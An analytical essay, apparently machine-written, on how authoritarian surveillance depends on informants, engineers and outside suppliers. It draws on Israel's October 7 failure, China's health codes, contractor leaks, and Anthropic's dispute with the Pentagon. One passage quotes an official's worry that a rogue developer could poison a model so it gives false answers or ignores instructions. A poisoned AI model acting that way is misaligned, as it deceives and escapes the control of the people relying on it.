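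Yossi Yehoshua, a military correspondent quoted by DW, wrote that Israel's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from advanced technology. The evidence supports part of this criticism. Officials overestimated the border barrier, some units expected software to replace Arabic speakers, and investigators found that the volume of information had made it unclear who was responsible for analysing it. But a technical tool helped produce the clearest warning of the night, and the Shin Bet concluded that its officers would have seen more if they had fully used their existing sensors.

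### Missing information and a wrong belief

Israel lacked some information, and it also misread what it had. These problems need different remedies, because more sources can't help an agency that explains away whatever they report. Let *L* be how many times likelier a sign is before an attack than on an ordinary night. If the signs are independent, then:

odds of an attack after the signs = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ …

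Suppose an officer thinks the chance of an attack is 1 percent and receives five signs, each three times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. Any one sign alone raises the chance to about 3 percent, and he can reasonably take no action. All five together raise it to 71 percent if they are independent. But the signs may share a cause, such as a Hamas exercise, in which case they raise the chance by less.

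A second officer sees the same five signs, but he believes Hamas doesn't want a war, so before weighing them he puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. Together, the signs raise his estimate to only 2.4 percent. If he instead had only a trusted spy's report, and such a report was 1,000 times more likely before an attack than at other times, his estimate would rise to just 9 percent.

Both problems occurred in Israel. Different offices held different pieces of information, and two unusual signals that military intelligence had noticed never became part of the Shin Bet's intelligence picture. The army's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have raised the alarm. But they also described officers who were sure of their assumptions and interpreted each sign to fit them. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* quotes their phrase for the result,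 "a false sense of intelligence superiority."

The wrong belief seems to have mattered more. In November 2025 a committee of military experts under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the army had enough good information to justify an alert, if officers had analysed it professionally, and that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, also blamed both leaders who would not question their assumptions and a decision to move intelligence resources away from Gaza.

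The officers' innocent explanation had some basis, which helps explain why it persisted. Documents that Israel later seized show that Hamas did fear an Israeli attack after the holidays. That fear could have led Hamas to make some of the same preparations it would make for an invasion.

More human sources, even low-ranking ones, might still have helped. The army's investigators said dozens of operatives knew of the attack at first, hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. Hamas had over 10,000 fighters. If 500 of them knew by Friday evening, a source chosen at random from the fighters would have had a 5 percent chance of knowing. With 20 such sources, the chance that at least one knew would have been 64 percent. That source would then have had to reach a handler, tell the truth and be believed.

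Israel's analysts also made the same mistake without relying on a shared model. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who says that many people in military intelligence saw the danger in 1973, before Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, but their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A leader can't correct a mistake by promoting dissenters if there are none.

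### What happens to skills that people stop using

Israeli officers discounted the 3:03 warning because they trusted their own theory over the signs the tool had found. Automation bias, as when London officers trusted a false face match over a man's identity documents, does not explain their decision. People who rely on a machine may also lose the ability to do the work without it.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it.

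Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But nobody assigned examinations to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

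A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
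|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while doing others unaided, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest decline.

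The studies apply best to police work that resembles the tasks they tested, such as watching video for suspicious movement. An officer used to having AI mark the screen may search less carefully when it fails. The studies offer only weak evidence about recruiting informants or judging a crowd's mood. Doctors also get faster feedback than intelligence officers. A laboratory can soon confirm what a doctor found, but an officer who misjudges a neighbourhood may not find out for years, if ever.

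Lost contacts are probably harder to restore than lost skill. A doctor can practise on the next patient, but a recruiter who returns after five years has to find somebody willing to talk.

### China keeps its informants

China has bought more surveillance technology than any other state, yet it still uses a very large number of informants. The political scientist Minxin Pei collected data on them from local government yearbooks for his book *The Sentinel State*. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), he estimates that general informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Most are unpaid. The estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

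Using the same method, he estimates that two mass surveillance programmes cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. That is roughly one informant for each person on the lists, although informants also watch everyone else.

Pei calls labour and organisation the backbone of China's surveillance system. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where listed people are, and around sensitive dates the authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Cameras and phone trackers miss people who wear masks or leave their phones at home. The state also spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, so its secret police can stay small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate of about 100,000 agents in the main domestic security agency. China would need 8.4 million to match the Stasi's ratio of staff to population.

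East Germany's informants made up about 1.1 percent of its population, close to Pei's upper estimate for China. But the comparison overstates the value of China's informants, because the Stasi's had handlers who could question them, and many of those Pei counts may report little of value. The yearbooks record the number of informants but not their quality. In Xinjiang, officials had to weed out worthless tips that people had submitted to raise their totals.

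Pei also says that outsiders know very little about how China's high-tech surveillance works, because the technical details are secret. That makes it hard to be sure that labour matters more than technology. His evidence does show that China added technology but kept its informants, at least up to the early 2020s. China could afford both because its domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR (2024).

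Governments that import Chinese cameras don't get China's informants. Pei thinks few could recruit a comparable network, because they lack the Communist Party's reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods. A regime with the cameras but no such network would be more exposed to plans that people make face to face.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, but it suggests that surveillance technology is supplementing human sources more than replacing them. Cheung and Lau found in 2025 that China's local policing still depended heavily on manpower. Procurement records show that police keep buying equipment, but give little indication of whether officers have stopped using informants. Tight budgets could even favour informants, since volunteers who report on their neighbours cost much less than technology. Local governments pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security costs, and Pei expects some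 to struggle with upkeep because facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning and data networks are prone to faults.

Israel has tried to rebuild its human sources while adding technology. The Shin Bet set up an online centre to monitor warnings and created warning models for each of its counterterrorism divisions. It also reorganised the units that run agents in Gaza by area, as it had already done in the West Bank.

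## Automated control during a crisis

A surveillance model is trained mostly on data from ordinary days, so it may perform worst when unrest starts. Suppose a system in the invented province, which has about one million people, wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000 on a normal day, raising about 1,000 false alerts. During a general strike, shopkeepers close at noon, parents fetch their children early, and thousands of people walk through the main square because the buses have stopped. If the system now wrongly flags 1.2 percent of people, it raises about 12,000 false alerts a day, even though it still classifies nearly 99 percent of the population correctly.

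The strike can also hide real targets, because an organiser no longer stands out when thousands of others behave as she does. Yang found that censorship software became less accurate during political crises.

### When alerts outrun the officers

Suppose the police can check 4,000 alerts a day. With 12,000 arriving, the queue grows by 8,000 a day and reaches 40,000 after five days. If officers take the alerts in order, the newest one will wait ten days. In general, with *a* new alerts a day and capacity for *c*, the wait in days after *t* days is:

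(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

An alert about tomorrow's march is useless if officers read it ten days later. The queue also remains after the strike ends. If new alerts fall back to 1,000 a day, officers have time for 3,000 old ones each day and need about 13 days to clear the queue.

Sorting alerts by priority can help a great deal. Suppose officers can handle a third of each day's alerts, and 120 of the alerts concern real organisers. Officers who pick alerts at random reach about 40 of those 120. If the software ranks 90 percent of the real ones in the top third, officers who start from the top reach 108. Software can also merge 200 alerts about the same crowd into one job and delete alerts about events that are over.

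But the ranking may come from the same model that the strike has made less accurate. If only half of the real alerts now reach the top third, officers find 60. Ignoring the bottom 8,000 alerts has the same effect as raising the threshold, and misses just as many targets. If 6,000 alerts are real, even a perfect ranking leaves 2,000 of them unchecked. The queue also omits any organiser who triggered no alert.

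A language model could read all 12,000 alerts in minutes. That would shorten the wait for a first review, but officers would still have to make the visits.

### Taking over from a machine

Officers may also have to do work that the software normally does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is hard, using factories and aircraft as examples. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but their skills have faded because they seldom use them.

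A person who takes over from an automated system during a crisis also lacks a sense of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A police commander whose software has assigned patrols for two years may have to place 300 officers around a square with no such preparation. He may not know which streets are blocked or why the software sent half his officers to the railway station.

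Watching the software doesn't keep an operator ready to take over. People can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge pointed out that making them keep a log doesn't work either, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a problem by correcting for it. If public anger doubles the number of complaints and censorship software deletes the extra ones, the number still visible stays flat until the software can't keep up. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and that they monitor unusual changes. A ministry could follow her advice by tracking deletions as well as the complaints that remain.

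Her other remedies were regular practice at manual control and training on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Operators may need the most training for the systems that least often need their help. A police force with unreliable software might therefore cope better in a riot than one with excellent software, because its officers improvise every week. But police work differs from running a chemical plant, because officers keep some of the skills they need by managing football crowds. The colonoscopy trials also gave conflicting results on how much skill doctors lose.

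### How China's health codes worked

Software that controls the gates at every station and shop can fail in a crisis in at least three ways, all of which happened with China's Covid health codes. Its servers may crash, leaving the gates useless. A rule meant for a few dozen people may shut out a whole town. The gates may also keep enforcing a rule after leaders have dropped it.

China's health codes supported its "zero-Covid" policy of stamping out every outbreak. Cities began introducing them in February 2020, and *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports at least 900 million users in more than 300 cities. An app combined what people reported about themselves with phone locations, travel records and test results, and showed a green, yellow or red code. A green code let people into shops, offices and trains, while yellow or red meant testing, restrictions or quarantine.

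Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Heterogeneous Impacts of Geolocated mHealth Tracing on Spatiotemporal Transmission*, list the main rules in Jiangsu province:

| Reason | Code |
|---|---|
| Visited a high-risk area in the past 14 days | Red |
| Close contact of an infected person | Red |
| Visited a medium-risk area in the past 14 days | Yellow |
| Had symptoms such as fever | Yellow |
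| Contact of a close contact | Yellow |
| Phone was near an infected person's phone | Yellow |

Other places used vaguer rules. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that in Zhejiang province, "belonging to groups relevant to the epidemic" could turn a code red.

People did most of the checking at the gates. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) draws on 38 interviews with residents from spring 2020. Guards stood at entrances to check phones, and one community worker had to put up iron fences because her estate had too many entrances. Some guards barely looked, so residents showed old screenshots. A student in Tianjin whose code turned red for no reason he knew of climbed a wall to get home. A hotline worker could only file an appeal for him, and at 2 am the code turned green again without explanation.

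### Rules that caught too many people

In November 2021 the city of Chengdu flagged anyone whose phone had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-metre square as an infected person's phone in the previous 14 days. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Epidemic history investigation* that this rule flagged 82,000 people within four hours and more than 450,000 in all. Twenty-seven of them were infected, or about one in 16,700.

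That precision would be dreadful for a police force, but the city declared an end to the outbreak three weeks after it began. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one city's experience can't prove the method works. The low precision was tolerable largely because a flagged person could clear herself with two negative tests in three days, and police have no similar test to clear someone flagged for dissent.

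Officials could also widen a rule overnight. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics, one city began requiring anyone who had bought medicine for a fever, cough or dry throat to take a test before their code would return to green, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. A state newspaper posted that everyone in Minquan, a county of 700,000 people in Henan province, had received a red or yellow code. According to Sixth Tone, the post later disappeared, and the authorities above the county said they had "corrected" a policy that applied to people who had visited hotspots.

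In Jiangsu, software flagged people faster than staff dealt with them. Cheng and colleagues write that the software gave out yellow codes at about the time officials reported a case. Staff then took an average of three days to confirm each person's risk and another three to put people into quarantine.

### The crashes in Xi'an

Xi'an, a city of about 12 million people, had an outbreak in December 2021 and went into lockdown. Its health-code app crashed on 20 December and again on 4 January. Sun (2022), in *Behind the Collapse of Xi'an Covid-19 App*, reports that engineers took about 24 hours to restore it the first time and two hours the second.

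The city said the second crash happened because the number of users rose to ten times its level before the outbreak, which caused a firewall to block data. Engineers had already raised the system's capacity to 40,000 queries a second. If every resident's phone had sent 100 queries over two days of mass testing, the average would have been only about 7,000 a second. But people check their codes at the same times of day, and Sun concludes that the system's design couldn't handle so many queries at once.

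The crash hindered the work the app was meant to support. Some residents complained that they couldn't leave home to get tested, on the day by which the city had hoped to reach zero new cases. People also needed a code to enter a hospital. The Japan Times (2022) describes an online video about a woman who lost her baby after a hospital kept her outside for more than two hours because she couldn't show a valid code, but the article doesn't establish that the crash was to blame. The city suspended the head of its data bureau, who had advised residents not to open the app unnecessarily.

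A ministry can plan for such a crash by deciding in advance what the guards should do. Liu found that when health codes failed in several places in early 2020, some guards wrote down names and phone numbers on paper, while others turned everyone away.

### Red codes for bank depositors

In Henan the software worked, but officials misused it against bank depositors. Four rural banks froze withdrawals in April 2022, and depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Their health codes turned red, even though no city in the province had a Covid risk area at the time, according to Fortune (2022).

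China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the official findings. Two officials at Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre decided to block the depositors, and two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried it out. They turned 1,317 codes red, including those of 871 people who weren't in the province. The authorities dismissed one official, demoted another and gave the other three lesser punishments.

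The red codes could stop a depositor from boarding a train, presumably the aim, but they didn't end the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a report of a July protest that ended in violence. The codes also showed the public that local officials could turn a health measure against anyone. Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, reported new red codes among depositors only weeks after the punishments.

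### The sudden end of zero-Covid

By late 2022 the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it. The central government wanted looser controls, but many local officials kept strict ones. Caixin's *Beijing Shames Local Authorities for 'One-Size-Fits-All' Covid Policies* (2022) reports that the national health authority publicly named offending cities in early November. On 10 November the Communist Party's top leaders approved 20 measures to ease controls. Protests broke out across the country on 26 November. Global Times' *State Council COVID prevention team exposes problems of excessive COVID controls* (2022) reports that officials in Beijing were still complaining of excessive local controls on 3 December.

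Local officials had good reason to be slow to relax controls. In *China's Covid-19 health code*, Zhang describes their fear of losing their jobs if they missed a case. China's leaders had also spent most of the year condemning doubts about zero-Covid, so a city that relaxed early took a political risk.

On 7 December Beijing announced ten further measures, and many local governments then rushed to reopen. The Diplomat's *How Beijing Accidentally Ended the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) argues that the central government had planned gradual changes. As ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* summarises the argument, local officials took Beijing's signals to mean a quick end to the policy and feared being left behind. But Reuters reporting carried by Firstpost describes a decision at the top, in which Li Qiang, soon to become premier, brought forward a reopening that officials had planned to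 complete in March.

The government switched off its national travel-tracking app on 13 December. The China Project's *The end of China's national COVID-tracking app* (2022) noted that some local apps were still running.

China was badly prepared. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, argues that local officials hadn't dared to stock up on fever medicine because doing so could have looked disloyal. China's chief epidemiologist estimated that 80 percent of the population caught the virus between early December and mid-January. Disputed official figures put hospital deaths at nearly 60,000. The state also could no longer track the epidemic. The health commission reported 4,128 new cases on 23 December, the day it later identified as the peak.

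### Testing the idea of threshold whiplash

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this reversal as a case of what they call threshold whiplash, a cycle in which controls tighten, people push back, and the controls are abruptly loosened. They argue that rigid cut-offs and false red codes built up the anger behind the protests.

Some of the evidence supports them. Pei thinks the protests turned a planned gradual exit into a sudden one. Reported infections also fell around the Party congress in October and doubled soon afterwards, which would fit a tightening at a sensitive moment, although Pei notes that officials may have hidden cases. Policy in some cities was closer to whiplash than the national decision was. In an interview that ChinaSource quotes, the political scientist Deborah Seligsohn describes cities that opened a little, found too many infections and cracked down again.

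But Pei considers the protests less important than Omicron and the cost of fighting it. He doubts that the crowds were large and thinks the Party could have crushed them quickly. The Party also had less political reason to keep the policy once the congress was over.

More accurate health codes wouldn't have solved the problem of scale. In the week when the protests began to force a change, China reported more than 4,000 infections a day. At Chengdu's rate of about 16,700 people flagged for each infection found, that would have meant flagging about 67 million people a day, before allowing for overlaps. Even software that flagged only infected people would have sent more of them into isolation every day as Omicron spread. The policy did end abruptly, but false alarms explain only part of why it ended.

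Judging by the published rules, AI also played little part. A clerk with the same records could have applied the rules in Jiangsu or Chengdu by hand, though far more slowly. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish exactly how companies had designed the system, so some cities may have used more sophisticated methods. Politics often mattered more than the code. One journalist near Wuhan told Liu that local staff kept him at home for two more weeks after his code had turned green. The health codes are therefore good evidence about relying on automatic gates, but weak evidence about how well a trained model would predict unrest.

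### Speed, overrides and newer models

Automation can also help a government act before a crisis grows. Cheng and colleagues modelled six outbreaks in Jiangsu and estimated that, without the codes, total infections would have been 2.6 times higher in one Delta outbreak and about 30 times higher in the worst Omicron one. They call these upper bounds because the main simulations did not assume that human tracers would keep working. The province's disease control centre also co-wrote the study. Still, the researchers found that a delay of five days or more could let an outbreak escape control in some cities. Calls to join a protest can also spread quickly, so a fast but imprecise response might serve a regime better than an accurate one a week later.

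Leaders can also override software. Caixin's *China Unplugs Travel Tracking System as Covid Curbs Ease* (2022) reports that the operator of the travel-tracking app gave one day's notice before shutting it down on government orders, after 34 months of use. Local codes were harder to change because each city ran its own.

An order also has to reflect what is happening. A ruler has no reason to intervene if the surveillance system wrongly shows that the country is calm, and may be unable to intervene if a communications blackout has disabled the police network.

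Newer models may handle unforeseen cases better. One of the people Liu interviewed had a chronic sore throat and lied about it on her health-code form because she expected the app to treat it as a sign of Covid. With a language model, she could have explained her condition and answered a follow-up question about how long her throat had been sore. Operators could also give the model new instructions in plain words during a strike, such as to ignore people walking home because the buses have stopped.

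Instructions may not be enough, though. In the coded-speech tests by Firoozfar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 still missed most of the disguised Chinese phrases after reading a description of common tricks, and a riot would be a harder test. A ministry could test its model on records of an earlier strike, although people may behave differently in the next one. Someone at the ministry would also have to understand the new situation well enough to describe it to the model while 12,000 alerts a day are arriving.

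## Dependence on a few engineers and outside suppliers

Rewriting a model's instructions during a strike is probably a job for an engineer, and a ministry may have very few who can do it. A police state that relied on paper records spread its power across thousands of officers, none of whom could change much alone. Automation moves much of that power to the people who hold the administrator passwords, train the models, set the thresholds and keep the servers running.

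A small team can build software that a very large country uses. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu) reproduces a history that MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote of itself. Seven people formed the team in January 2012, and it became an important part of the research behind the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering internet traffic. One of its software platforms went into large-scale use in 2014, and the history names only 15 members up to that point, not counting students. Some later moved to Geedge Networks, the company reported to be developing "political risk" scores. Other agencies and contractors also build and run parts of the Great Firewall, so these 15 people never controlled all of it.

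### How officers and engineers can fail a ruler

Police officers who dislike their orders can work slowly, skip visits, warn a friend or refuse to march. One such officer does little damage, but a ruler is in danger when thousands refuse together, though he often has warning.

Of the other options engineers have, quietly altering the system may be the hardest to notice. Suppose the police in the invented province use a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of harmless people and catches 94 of the 100 organisers. If one officer in 20 secretly skips his visits, the police miss about five of those 94. If one engineer makes the threshold stricter, so that it flags 0.01 percent of harmless people, they miss 12. The engineer's commander would see false alerts fall from 1,000 to 100 and precision rise from 9 to 45 percent, and might praise him for improving the system.

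Open sabotage is more dramatic than covert sabotage but easier to discover. An engineer who wiped a database or locked out the other administrators could stop work in every police station at once. His colleagues would know within minutes, and they could restore the system from backups unless he had destroyed those too.

An engineer can also weaken the system by leaving. If she was the only person who understood how the face-matching software connects to the identity registry, the next fault may go unrepaired. A ruler who arrests her on suspicion of disloyalty causes the same problem.

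### Competence and loyalty

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler's choice of staff in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The vizier in their model is a close adviser whom plotters may try to recruit. A competent vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, and therefore when to change sides.

For example, suppose two of every ten plots would succeed with the vizier's help. He gains the equivalent of ten years' salary by joining a successful plot and loses the equivalent of five by joining a failed one. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart would lose two years' salary on average by joining one (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2), so he stays loyal. One who can recognise the two that would succeed joins both. The ruler must either outbid the plotters or hire a less competent vizier, and Egorov and Sonin expect weak rulers in particular to hire the less competent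 one.

Like the competent vizier, an engineer who runs a national surveillance system may be among the first to know that the regime is losing control, because he can see alerts from every province before anyone summarises them for the ruler.

The example shows why a ruler might distrust talent, but it can't predict how often engineers will defect. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's two creators, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

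Subordinates with good prospects outside the regime also have less reason to protect the ruler. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be while also doing a job such as running economic policy. A skilled programmer could work for a bank, a foreign company or the next government, while a mediocre official who owes his post to the ruler probably could not. But an engineer who wrote software for mass detention may fear prosecution if the regime falls, and so have a strong reason to defend it.

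Choosing people for loyalty over skill also does more harm in an automated system, because one incompetent engineer can set a bad threshold for the whole country, while an incompetent police chief mismanages only one town.

### Splitting access among rivals

Rulers who fear a coup have long divided their soldiers and police among rival organisations that watch one another. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that such agencies gather worse intelligence because they compete instead of sharing what they know, and that they use more violence as a result.

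A ministry can similarly divide technical power by requiring several engineers to approve each change. Suppose ten engineers maintain the province's system. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of being disloyal and can be reached nine times out of ten when a change is urgent. The table shows what happens as the ministry requires more approvals from the engineers on duty.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough of the ten are disloyal to approve a harmful change | Chance that an urgent change is delayed because someone is unreachable |
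|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | 1% | 27% |

Disloyal engineers would also have to find each other, which is dangerous in a police state. But friends from the same laboratory may decide to defect together, so their loyalties aren't independent. Giving the approvals to people from rival departments, who trust each other less, should make this less likely, though they would probably argue for a long time over which of them caused a fault.

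Requiring approvals does not stop a person from copying files he is allowed to read. The ministry can limit this by letting each contractor see only part of the data, but every extra contractor brings in more people who could leak it.

The Chinese company i-Soon, which hacked and monitored people for the police and intelligence agencies, shows some of the problems with using rival contractors. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes an industry in which companies constantly poach each other's employees and tools. A competitor, Chengdu 404, sued i-Soon over a software contract. Clients sent lists of targets, which i-Soon's staff sometimes misread. One employee reported breaking into a university he thought was on the latest list, but his boss told him it wasn't.

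### Four leaks from Chinese contractors

Leaks are the best-documented way that technical secrets have escaped China's surveillance industry, but it is much less clear how many of the leaks came from insiders.

| Leak | What came out | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Military contractor, reported by AP in 2025 | Thousands of pages of classified documents, blueprints and ledgers | An unnamed whistleblower |
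| Landasoft, reported by AP in 2025 | More than 20,000 emails and a large database | Unknown |
| i-Soon, February 2024 | More than 500 documents, including contracts and staff chats | Unknown, though some analysts suspect an employee |
| Geedge Networks, September 2025 | 572 GiB of files, including source code and work logs | Unknown |

The military contractor's files are the clearest case. Kang writes that a whistleblower took them out of China and an intermediary gave them to AP. The word "whistleblower" suggests an insider, although Kang doesn't say what job the person had. An intermediary also supplied the Landasoft files, which exposed the software used to flag people in Xinjiang. Kang doesn't say how that person got them, so an employee could have copied them or an outsider could have broken in.

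AP's investigation also relied on interviews with dozens of current and former executives, officials, officers and engineers from China. Most stayed anonymous because they feared for themselves and their families.

Two analysts who spoke to Krebs on Security suspected that the i-Soon leaker was an insider. The company's chats were full of complaints about long hours and low pay, which suggest a motive. The files appeared on the first working day after the Chinese New Year, and someone had registered the email account behind the release a month earlier, but this timing shows only that the leaker planned ahead. *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024) reports that the source was unknown and quotes an analyst who thought a rival contractor or a foreign intelligence service could also have done it.

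The damage to the police seems to have been limited. I-Soon had listed the Ministry of Public Security, 11 provincial-level security bureaus and some 40 city police departments as clients. Its website went offline, but an employee said managers had told staff that the leak wouldn't affect business much and to work as normal.

The Geedge leak also gave opponents information they could use. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million web domains from the files and tested them in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked domains missing from both of the lists censorship researchers use most often. The files also included lists of VPN servers, which could help developers of tools for getting around censorship. But the files contained few explicit blocklists, because those are sensitive customer data. Keeping some information with the customers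 may have limited the leak.

Wu writes that a research consortium had spent nine months on the material, so the files had left Geedge long before the public release. A regime may not know that someone has copied its source code until the code is published.

In all four cases, someone copied information, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the systems stopped. The leaks therefore aren't evidence that engineers would disable a state's surveillance during an uprising. A leaker can choose when to act and hide behind an intermediary, but someone who shuts down the cameras while crowds are in the street has to do it when the security services are looking for traitors and few other people could be responsible.

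### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A ministry that trusts all its own engineers can still depend on a company it doesn't control. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud service to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

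Microsoft had trouble finding out what its customer was doing. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the company had examined its own accounts and emails but hadn't opened the customer's files. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy may therefore have to rely on information leaked by others to learn of a use it should refuse.

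Microsoft employees had also protested. About a dozen lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance*. Smith credited the newspaper rather than the protesters, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

The Israeli army's Unit 8200 probably lost little when Microsoft cut off its access. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes *The Guardian*'s report that the unit appeared to move the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Microsoft acted weeks later. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

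### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department had a harder time replacing a supplier. Until early 2026, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the only AI model authorised for its classified work. After an American raid captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a software contractor, whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a warning that the military could lose access to Claude during a fight. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it gave false answers or ignored instructions.

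The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

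Other companies soon took the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours, and by 1 May seven companies had signed agreements, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. That was about nine weeks after Amodei's refusal. The Pentagon had given itself six months to phase Claude out, and it kept using Claude in the war with Iran. A police force that lost its only model overnight during an uprising would have no model to use while it arranged a replacement.

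Having several suppliers helps less if they all object to the same uses. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. One of OpenAI's leading robotics engineers resigned over surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

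A government can punish a supplier that refuses its demands, which may discourage others from refusing. In August a federal judge ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation and struck it down. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic petitioned against the ruling in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case. A company that refused an authoritarian government at home would probably have much less hope of winning in court.

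### Sanctions and substitutes

Foreign governments can also force a supplier to leave. Sandvine, which makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, left Pakistan in 2023 under US sanctions. Geedge took over the national filtering system and reportedly reused Sandvine's hardware, according to Lantern (2025). The case shows that a sanctioned supplier's equipment can stay in use after the supplier leaves, but one country is not enough to support Lantern's broader conclusion that such departures don't disrupt national filtering.

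A regime can sometimes copy technology it used to buy. Landasoft, for example, resold IBM's police software before copying it. Replacing advanced AI is harder because it also takes chips, which is one reason Amodei supports export controls on them. But chips already in a police data centre keep working under export controls, so the controls are more likely to slow a surveillance system's growth than to shut the system down. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. China's police can fall back on domestic models if foreign suppliers cut them off, but a smaller state that rents foreign models may have no alternative of its own.

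### Whether a smaller staff is safer

A ruler may still prefer to depend on a few engineers, because he can afford to pay them very well. Giving 50 engineers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, less than the $90 million needed to give an extra $1,000 to each member of a staff the size of the Stasi's. Fifty people are also few enough for the security services to check their families, read their messages and watch them at work. High pay and close monitoring are a strong answer to the risk of betrayal, provided that the ruler spends the money and the watchers are competent. But a watcher who knows the system well enough to notice that an engineer has changed a threshold could also be tempted to tamper with it.

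The I-Soon case suggests real governments may be less careful. The company held the highest secrecy clearance open to a company not owned by the state, yet its employees complained of low pay and told their bosses how much they had lost gambling online at work.

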